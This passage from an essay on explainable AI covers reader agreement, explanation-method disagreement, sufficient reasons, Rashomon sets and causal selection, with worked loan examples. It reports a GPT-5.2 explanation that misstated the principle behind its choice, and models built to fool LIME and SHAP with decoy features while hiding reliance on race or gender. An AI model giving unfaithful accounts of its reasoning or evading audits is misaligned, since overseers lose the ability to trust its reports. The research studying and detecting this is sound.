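| No late payments | 0.44 | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| Older accounts | 0.44 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| Typical debt ratio, no late payments | 0.78 | Grant | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
| Typical debt ratio, older accounts | 0.54 | Refuse | Grant | Refuse | Grant |
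| No late payments, older accounts | 0.48 | Refuse | Grant | Grant | Grant |

The chart readers agree on all six cases, so their kappa is 1, but they are right about only three. The letter readers also average three, with Ann right four times and Ben twice, but they agree on only two cases. That is one fewer than expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.33. The chart and the letter are equally good by accuracy alone, but the difference in agreement shows that the letter is ambiguous and the chart, for these readers, is not. Agreement doesn't establish fidelity, however, since both chart readers would advise Maria to pay off her debts and apply again, and the bank would refuse her again.

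The example also shows why a test needs a comparison group and a balanced set of cases. Someone who had seen neither explanation could get five out of six right by always predicting a refusal.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran one of the first careful tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 test sessions with undergraduates. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In forward simulation, participants studied examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then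 with them. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the correct label or by assuming that the output never changed.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved participants' accuracy. LIME's feature scores raised it by 11 percentage points on the income data, from an average of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known example raised it by about 10 points in counterfactual simulation. Both results are uncertain, because the margins of error were around 9 points. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons, so they could expect about one to look significant by chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would get the answers right.

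The results don't show that rules are easier to use than scores. On the income data, rules from Anchors raised accuracy by 5 points, less than LIME did, but the difference could be chance. One movie review shows how a clear rule can still be unhelpful. The model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and readers had to guess how the model would rate it.

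### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in sentences instead of pictures. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether people could use such explanations to predict a model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

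People sometimes disagreed about what an explanation implied. In one example, a model said that a monkey would not outlive a human and gave the average lifespans of both. Some readers thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't tell, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told participants to make a prediction only if the explanation, combined with common sense, logically implied an answer. Participants also had to pass a qualifying test. Even so, agreement (kappa) was only 0.50 for general-knowledge questions and 0.27 for judgments about which of two responses people would prefer. Ordinary readers without these instructions would probably agree less.

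On the general-knowledge questions, readers' predictions matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison with people who hadn't seen them. The plausibility of an explanation to people had almost no correlation with the accuracy of predictions made from it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new question. One read an explanation that compared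 mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Most of the newer studies use language models as the readers, which allows far larger tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the answers with and without the explanations. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

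normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalized gain is 30%. Across the models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Most of this gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the predictors got an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, it fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

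Mayne and colleagues also found that readers sometimes agreed on an error. All five predictors were wrong for 6% to 15% of the explanations from ten of the models. If each predictor had been wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. Some of these errors may be due to randomness in the explained model's answers, but for the two models they checked, randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall in accuracy.

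In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to continue, and explained the choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was false but unambiguous, since the principle clearly implies that the car should go straight both times.

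An explanation's wording can matter as much as its content. Hong and Roth tested how well an AI reader could predict a model's answers to other questions about a passage in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Quoting the passage's most influential sentence in a fixed template raised the reader's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while giving only the most influential word or word fragment made almost no difference. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most, by 18 to 24 points, but much of that gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. One model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the reader predicted that model's answers and by 18 when it predicted other models' answers.

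Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that a reader can use. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when their reasoning let another AI predict their answers to altered questions. When the alteration removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the score for detecting whether the hint had influenced the answer rose by 35 points. On more general alterations, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

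In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for model behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused the error. An AI reader had to predict the effect of such edits, and descriptions of the model's internal activity from three different tools didn't improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior. But when an edit did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases, so the reader had to guess how the two were connected.

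### Unambiguous to whom?

One could object that none of these tests measures a property of the explanation itself, because interpretation depends on the reader's knowledge. In 2018, Ras and colleagues thought that existing methods suited experts, and they knew of none for lay users. Dembinsky and colleagues note that what people infer from an explanation depends on their mental model of the system, and that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the reader's cultural background. The students with decision lists showed that even rules are clear only to people who know how to read them.

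Whether an explanation is unambiguous depends partly on its audience, but researchers can still measure it by specifying the audience and testing how much its members agree. If experts agree with each other and lay readers don't, training or a short guide may be enough. If experts also disagree, the explanation itself is probably ambiguous. Researchers also need to compare the two groups' interpretations, because each group could agree internally on a different one.

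Expertise can't supply information that an explanation lacks. An expert wouldn't make the chart readers' mistake, but Maria's chart doesn't show what she would score with a typical debt ratio, so the expert can only say that the outcome is uncertain. A test should therefore allow "can't tell" as an answer, as Chen and colleagues did. Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time. This prevents a method from looking good by covering only a few cases, but researchers then can't tell a misreading from a guess. They can avoid both problems by recording how often readers decline to answer and then asking for their best guess.

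AI readers are the right test subjects if the explanation is for an automated monitor, but they may be poor substitutes for people. In the study with 28 participants, an AI judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The AI judges could decline to guess, which may explain part of that gap. Still, a bank that wants to know how applicants will understand its letters should test the letters on applicants.

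## What if several different explanations fit the same decision?

Testing a letter on applicants can show whether they all read it the same way, but not whether the bank could have sent a different letter that was equally true. Maria's bank could have truthfully cited either her debt ratio or her late payments. The problem is easier to see in a smaller model that uses only two facts about each applicant.

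### Refused twice

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose income is low or whose debt is high, and accepts everyone else. Daniel has both. The lender writes that it refused him because his income is low. That explanation is true, since a low income always leads to refusal, and unambiguous. He finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the lender refuses him again, this time because his debt is high.

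Both letters are true, but the first left out the debt, which would have led to the refusal by itself. If the lender adds the debt to that letter, Daniel gets two reasons instead of one. This is a simple case of the conflict between unambiguity and completeness, since a complete explanation has to include more than one reason.

Other kinds of explanation handle Daniel's case differently. The only counterfactual explanation changes both facts, because the lender would still refuse him if just one changed. Shapley values attribute the refusal equally to the two facts. To compute them, we count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and start from an applicant with neither problem. If we add the low income first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and adding the high debt changes nothing, so the income gets the full 1. If we add the debt first, the debt gets the full 1. Each fact's Shapley value is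 the average over the two orders, which is ½.

These scores satisfy additive completeness, but they would be the same if the lender refused only people who had both problems. In that case, whichever fact we added second would get all the credit, so each would again average ½. Daniel would then need to fix only one problem instead of two. A chart with two equal bars therefore fits both models, even though the right advice for Daniel is different in each.

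### How many sufficient reasons can a decision have?

Each of Daniel's two facts is what researchers call a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation. Siala and colleagues give the formal definition. Let v be the case, κ the model and c its output for v. A set X of features is sufficient if, for every possible case x:

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision in every possible case, but no longer does so if we remove any one of them. Covering every possible case is a strict requirement. Maria's debt ratio leads to refusal in an otherwise typical applicant, but it is a sufficient reason only if no income, however high, could make up for it.

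Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, worked out what one can say about a decision that has several sufficient reasons. In their example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Susan passed the exam and has high grades but meets neither of the other two conditions, so her admission has one sufficient reason, the exam together with the grades. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, so his admission has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the work experience and the exam with the earlier application.

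Darwiche and Hirth call all the sufficient reasons together, joined by "or", the complete reason. They allow the word "because" only if there is exactly one sufficient reason. They can say that the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades, but they can't use "because" for Greg, whose decision has more than one sufficient reason. By this standard, the lender shouldn't have used "because" in its first letter to Daniel. It could have used another form they define: "We would have refused you even if your income had been adequate, because your debt is high." That sentence is hardly longer and would have saved Daniel a wasted application.

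Greg's two reasons both include the exam, but Daniel's have no facts in common. A fact appears in every sufficient reason exactly when some change to that fact alone would reverse the decision. If the reasons have no facts in common, no single improvement by the applicant will change the decision.

Two reasons are manageable, but the number can grow quickly. Suppose another lender checks ten areas of an applicant's finances, with two tests in each, and accepts anyone who passes at least one test in every area. An applicant who passes all twenty tests has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons for her acceptance, because each reason contains one of the two tests from every area. With twenty areas, she would have more than a million.

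Decisions by real models can have far more explanations. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted the reasons for decisions by trees trained on 90 datasets. For a tree trained on lending data, the median decision had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons. The trees could grow without limit, and this one used over 1,100 yes-or-no conditions. Many of these were probably different cut-offs for the same few numbers, so a lot of the reasons may be near-duplicates. But decisions by smaller trees also had many reasons. For a tree that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the median was 16 and the maximum 444.

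There were far fewer counterfactual explanations. The median lending decision had 157, and they were typically three conditions long, compared with 16 for a sufficient reason. The applicant to the lender with ten areas has 1,024 sufficient reasons for her acceptance but only ten minimal ways to lose it, because each way consists of failing both tests in one area. Audemard and colleagues also prove that a computer can list all the counterfactuals for a decision tree in a reasonable time, whereas there can be too many sufficient reasons to list.

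### When attribution methods disagree

A method that searches for sufficient reasons can show users that a decision has several. Feature attribution returns one set of scores, and users discover the alternatives only when they try another method.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the decision according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

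All but one of the data scientists thought that the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore designed six measures that ignore size and compare only the order and the signs of the scores. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Three others have the same denominator but count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare the order of a chosen set of features.

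As an example, take Maria's Shapley values, which rank her features as debt ratio (−), late payments (−), young accounts (−) and income (+). Suppose a second method ranks them as debt ratio (−), young accounts (+), late payments (−) and income (+). With k = 3, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it compares | Value for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-three lists | 3/3 |
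| Rank agreement | The same, if they also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if they also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, if they also have the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all four features (Spearman's coefficient) | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

The two methods agree perfectly on which three features matter most, but disagree on whether Maria's young accounts hurt or helped her.

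Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets, including LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling combinations of features. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven facts about each of several thousand criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, looked better, but they used the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure couldn't fall below 0.6.

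The methods disagreed more on longer inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top eleven words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

People had no good way to decide between the methods. When 25 researchers and practitioners saw conflicting explanations and chose one, their most common reasons were that the method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%) and that its output matched their intuition (32%). The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do, comes from only 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work.

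Explanation methods still disagree in some cases. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, on a dataset of German loan applicants. The methods showed similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the state of the applicant's checking account. For other features, they sometimes gave the same feature value different importance, or even opposite signs.

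### Different questions and wrong answers

Two methods can disagree because they answer different questions, or because at least one of them is wrong. The table shows how far correct scores can differ, with three sets for Maria's loan refusal that all use the typical applicant as the baseline.

| Feature | Change when a typical applicant gets Maria's value | Shapley value | Change due to Maria's value when her other facts stay the same |
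|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.34 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Late payments | −0.28 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Young accounts | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Income | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) call these pure, partial and full effects. They prove that, with the same baseline, such scores differ only because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Maria's debts and late payments interact, so their scores vary, while her accounts and income don't interact with anything. In Daniel's case, each fact has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of ½ and a full effect of 0, so an explainer could correctly tell him that his low income accounts for all, half or none of the refusal.

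The choice of baseline can have an equally large effect. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, warns that a region that is important to the model can receive a low score merely because its values match the baseline. Maria's debt would likewise get a score of zero if the bank compared her with her brother, who has the same debt ratio.

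Methods also differ in how they fill in a feature they treat as missing. Some draw values without regard to the person's other facts, while others draw only values that are realistic given those facts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches yield the same Shapley values only if the features are independent. Suppose Maria's bank also fed her number of credit cards into the model, but the model ignored it. If people with many cards tend to have high debts, the second approach would still give the cards a negative score. That score would correctly reflect what her cards suggest about the model's output, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model used them.

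Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question. But once the question is specified, a method can still answer it incorrectly. For example, if KernelSHAP takes too few samples, its scores may be wrong because they differ from the exact Shapley values for the same baseline.

Such sampling errors probably explain little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, and on COMPAS they calculated the Shapley values exactly, from all 128 combinations of the seven features. Their results for gradient-based methods also suggest that methods disagree because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Both measure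 how steeply the output changes as a feature changes. Two other methods estimate a feature's contribution to the output by multiplying such slopes by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline. These two also agreed with each other, but they mostly disagreed with the first pair.

The two causes are sometimes hard to separate. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when a model receives people's ages in bands instead of as exact numbers. Changes in SHAP's score for age tended to track changes in the model's output (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), but changes in LIME's score were only weakly related to them (about 0.10). This may be because LIME reports a slope, which can stay the same when the output as a whole moves up or down. Noise could also explain it, since LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the analysis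 was repeated on the same person. The study does not establish which explanation is correct.

### Many models, one decision

There is a further source of variety if we also consider the models that the bank could have used but didn't. The models that perform almost as well as the best one form a Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(M) is the error of model M and M* is the best model, the set contains every model with:

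L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Models in the set can reach the same decisions in different ways. One lender might look only at income and another only at debt, and both would refuse Daniel.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much explanations vary across such models. The study trained four tree-based models and a linear one on each of 24 datasets, and compared their Shapley values for cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear model. On COMPAS, the main factor in the explanations for defendants rated as high-risk was prior convictions for one tree-based model and age for the linear model.

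Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study calculated exact Shapley values for the trees and used KernelSHAP for the linear model, so comparisons between the two types also changed the explanation method. When it applied LIME to both, the gap shrank from 0.26 (0.68 versus 0.42) to 0.08. In a further experiment, models of the same type agreed perfectly even when trained with different random seeds, but they were probably identical because the tree-building software makes no random choices at its default settings.

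Researchers also disagree about whether such variety is a fault. Thackshanaramana treats it as a sign of unreliable explanations, whereas Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that if two models reach the same decision in different ways, their explanations should differ. This seems right for anyone who wants to know why a particular model made a decision. If one lender looks only at income and another only at debt, they should give Daniel different reasons. Agreement across models matters instead for judging whether a reason reflects a pattern in the data or a quirk of the model the lender happened to choose.

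Rawal and colleagues also tested whether one can identify the correct explanation when a model is built to mislead. They used ten discriminatory models trained on loan and crime data. On realistic inputs, each model based its decisions only on gender or race. But LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of them unrealistic, and on the unrealistic ones these models used one or two harmless decoy features instead. LIME or SHAP would therefore report a decoy as the most important feature.

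Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that ranked either the protected feature or a decoy as most important, then checked which ones scored higher on three quality measures. Their own measure, AXE, uses only real cases. For each person, it finds the people in the data with the most similar values for the explanation's top-ranked features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for that person. The more accurate these predictions are, the better the explanation scores. AXE gave the correct explanation the higher score for all ten models. A measure of how much altering the important features changes the output failed to do so for three models, and a similar measure for the unimportant features failed for seven.

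So explanations from LIME and SHAP can fail to distinguish a discriminatory model from a harmless one, but a check on real cases can expose the deception. However, the experiment was narrower than the paper's title suggests. All its models used the protected feature on real cases, so it didn't test whether explanations can distinguish models that use different features for real people. Every decision also depended on a single feature. AXE can be used to rule out a false reason, but not to choose between two true ones. It would give Daniel's two possible letters equally perfect scores, because the lender refuses everyone with a low income and everyone with high debt.

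### What to report

The simplest response is to fix the question and the baseline before producing an explanation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of such choices for researchers to report. Stating the question and baseline takes a sentence or two and removes disagreements that come only from asking different questions. It can even resolve Daniel's case. If he asks what would have had to be different for the lender to accept him, the only minimal answer is both his income and his debt.

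But the counterfactual question doesn't always have a single answer. If the lender refused only people with both problems, the refusal would have one sufficient reason, containing both facts, and two counterfactuals, since changing either fact would reverse the decision. Greg's admission has two sufficient reasons and two counterfactuals. He would not have been admitted if he had failed the exam, or if he had no work experience and had not applied before.

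Herbinger and colleagues make the baseline more specific by splitting the population into groups within which different methods agree. For Daniel's lender, the method could separate people with high debt from the rest. The lender refuses everyone in the high-debt group whatever their income, so every method gives income a score of zero. However, the definition of the group is then part of the explanation, so Daniel needs to know it too. The method could equally well split people by income, so choosing between the two groupings still means choosing between his two reasons.

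Another response is to report all the sufficient reasons, which loses no fidelity. For Daniel, this adds only one clause, "Your income is low and your debt is high, and either would have been enough for us to refuse you." The explanation is still unambiguous, although it now gives two reasons. For the lending tree with 459 trillion reasons, a full list is impossible. Reporting only the shortest reasons helps, since the median lending decision had three of them, but some decisions had up to 192.

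A formula can be much shorter than a list of all the explanations. For the lender with ten areas, the complete reason is that the applicant passed one test or the other in each area. Stating this takes twenty tests instead of 1,024 lists of ten tests each. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows how to derive such formulas efficiently for decision trees. However, readers have to work through a chain of "and" and "or".

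An explainer can also report only the conditions that all the reasons share. Such an explanation is short and sound, but may not be enough to account for the decision. Greg would learn only that he passed the exam, which doesn't guarantee admission, and Daniel would learn nothing. In the lending data, a typical sufficient reason had 16 conditions, about eight of which appeared in every reason. In a bank's marketing data, it was three out of 14.

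Thackshanaramana similarly proposes comparing models and giving an explanation with confidence only if the average rank correlation between their explanations is above 0.7. In those cases, a further model agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. But this rule can lead the bank to withhold a correct explanation of the model it uses just because other models work differently.

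Averaging the methods' results keeps the explanation short but can make it less meaningful. It makes sense when the differences are noise, as with repeated runs of LIME. When the methods are used to answer different questions, the average may not answer any of them. Maria's −0.22 for debt is already such an average. Averaging a slope with a Shapley value is worse because they are different kinds of quantities.

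The strictest response is to accept only what several methods confirm. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set out two criteria. Under explanatory robustness, different methods with the same goal must give the same explanation for the same case and different explanations for different cases. Under explanation method robustness, each method by itself must first give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. The second criterion is necessary because methods can agree for bad reasons. In one experiment they describe, several kinds of heat map looked very similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random settings, so agreement between such maps would reveal little about what the network had learned.

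Schuster and Boge's argument is purely conceptual, and they leave open how closely explanations must match and whether those that pass are more often correct. They require the methods to have the same goal, which rules out comparing Maria's −0.34 with her −0.10. But this isn't enough in overdetermined cases. A common way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the facts and drop them one by one, as long as those that remain still guarantee the decision. A program that starts by dropping Daniel's income will return his debt, and one that starts by dropping his debt will return his income. Both programs have the same goal and both are right, but the criteria would reject both explanations because they differ.

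One can also change the model until the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. The explanations become more consistent, but they describe a different model. Herbinger and colleagues showed that pure, partial and full effects can't all agree while features interact, so a lender who trained for that kind of agreement would have to give up the rule that either problem alone is enough for a refusal.

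## How do people choose which causes to mention?

An explainer who can't report every true reason has to choose among them, as people often do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, later mapped the story's causes. Miller reports that the map contained over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, yet people who explain the accident mention only a few.

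In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill considered this choice essentially arbitrary because he saw no scientific basis for favouring one cause over the others. Most later writers disagree. The philosopher Germund Hesslow noted that different people tend to select the same causes. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, argues similarly that the causes in scientists' explanations don't look randomly chosen. However, the choice does depend on who is asking. In an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, three people correctly give different causes for the same road death because they are answering different questions: a doctor cites haemorrhage, a barrister negligent driving, and a town planner tall shrubs at the turning.

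### What made the difference

According to Hesslow, people always explain a difference, such as why one object has a property that others lack. They therefore leave out causes that the objects share. For example, six legs can't explain why Miller's arthropod classifier labeled a picture as a fly instead of a beetle, because beetles have six legs too.

The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this idea into a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, if Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, her being hot explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would be just as good a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

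Foils also make explaining easier, because the explainer can find a difference between two cases without knowing every cause of either. But people often ask only "Why P?" and leave the foil unstated. Peter Lipton showed that reading this as "Why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, since a full answer would still have to include all the causes of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. A system that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it, as the bank compares Maria with a typical applicant.

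An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports the contrastive view. They asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The first group mentioned many more features, while the second concentrated on those that set the category apart.

The Difference Condition narrows the choice of causes but often leaves more than one. Daniel's low income and high debt were each enough for the lender to refuse him, and both meet the condition when we compare him with an applicant it accepted.

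### Abnormal causes, and when people prefer normal ones

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals. It also couldn't have exploded as it did without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people don't give that as the reason. Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people select abnormal conditions. Every shuttle launches into air that contains oxygen, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals. People evidently don't select the most certain cause, because Hilton considered the seals only a likely cause, while the oxygen was a known one.

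"Abnormal" can mean forbidden as well as rare. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but less so if the rules let professors take pens. In another version, professors had always taken pens and assistants never had, so the assistant's behavior was the unusual one. People still tended to blame the professor, who broke the rule.

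Both pens had to go for the receptionist to run out. Icard and colleagues predicted that the preference for abnormal causes would reverse if either cause was enough by itself. They assume that people imagine alternatives to what happened. When people imagine the cause C as absent, they check whether it was necessary for the outcome, and when they imagine it as present, they check whether it would generally be sufficient. The more normal C is, the more often they imagine it as present:

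causal strength of C = P(not C) × necessity of C + P(C) × sufficiency of C

If the outcome needs both C and another cause A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If either cause is enough and both are present, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1.

Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants have a low income and, independently, 10% have high debt. For an applicant with both problems, the formula gives the following strengths:

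| Lender's rule | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only people with both problems | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 |
| Refuse people with either problem | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

People following the first rule should therefore cite debt, the rarer problem, while people following the second, as Daniel's lender does, should cite income, the more common one.

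Two experiments confirmed that the effect of abnormality on causal judgments reverses depending on whether an outcome requires two causes or only one. In the first, 426 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a man called Billy had caused an outcome, such as setting off a motion detector. When the outcome required two people's actions, they gave Billy higher ratings if he had broken a rule (5.61) than if he hadn't (3.37). When one person's action was enough, they gave him lower ratings if he had broken a rule (3.25) than if he hadn't (4.18). The second experiment found the same pattern for events that were unlikely but broke no rule.

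Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a different calculation. People imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what really happened, then select the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives. In their example, Alice draws one ball from a box where one of the ten balls is green and another from a box where four of the ten are blue. She wins only if she draws both a green and a blue ball, and she does. To imagine an alternative, people keep each draw as it was with probability *s* and otherwise draw again at random. At *s* = 0.73, the value that best fit their experiments, Alice gets the green ball in about 76% of the imagined games and a blue one in 84%. Winning then has a correlation of 0.75 with the green ball and 0.58 with the blue one, so people should say that she won because of the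 green ball.

Both models fit the nine sets of earlier results that Quillien and Lucas reanalyzed, but their own model did better in four new experiments they designed to distinguish between them. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) has since introduced a third model that performs as well as the leading ones. The reversal is better established than any formula for it.

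### Intention, necessity and robustness

People also prefer causes that somebody intended. Hilton and colleagues described a car accident on an icy road and varied how the ice got there. Participants rated the explanation highest when someone had sprayed the road with water on purpose, lower when someone had spilled water by accident, and lowest when the water came from a storm. People can also choose an intended cause over a nearer one. If a man dies from poison in his meal, people cite the poison as the cause of his death, unless they know somebody put it there to kill him, in which case they cite the murder.

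Some of a credit model's inputs may record what people did on purpose, even though the model itself has no intentions. Miller suggests that explanations could prioritize these inputs. Maria's late payments would then come before the age of her accounts, if she chose to pay late.

Three more criteria concern how a cause relates to its effect. Peter Lipton argued that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose either of two mutations makes a beetle grow longer wings, but only at certain temperatures. The temperature is a better explanation than the beetle's mutation, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. The philosopher James Woodward added that people prefer a cause that is sufficient on its own. A third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than the temperature together with one of the first two. Woodward and the psychologist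 Tania Lombrozo also argue that people prefer robust causes, which would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

Necessity and sufficiency can favor different explanations. For the college applicant Greg, necessity favors citing the exam alone, while sufficiency favors citing both the exam and his work experience.

### Degrees of responsibility

Necessity comes in degrees under a definition from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. They count how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause:

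degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of such changes, and anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 5–4, each of the candidate's five voters is decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote could decide the result, so N is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

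The definition also applies to the decisions about Daniel and Greg:

| Decision | Cause | What has to change first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's refusal (either problem is enough) | Low income | His debt | 1/2 |
| The same, if the lender refused only people with both problems | Low income | Nothing | 1 |
| Greg's admission | Passing the exam | Nothing | 1 |
| Greg's admission | Work experience | His earlier application | 1/2 |

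Daniel's degree of responsibility shows whether he has to fix one problem or two, which his Shapley values could not show because they were the same under both rules.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the measure also ignores how many ways a cause could have become decisive. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debt, or who has both a low income and late payments. To get the loan, an applicant with all three problems has to fix her debt and one of the other two. Each problem gets a responsibility of ½, even though the debt is the only one she has to fix.

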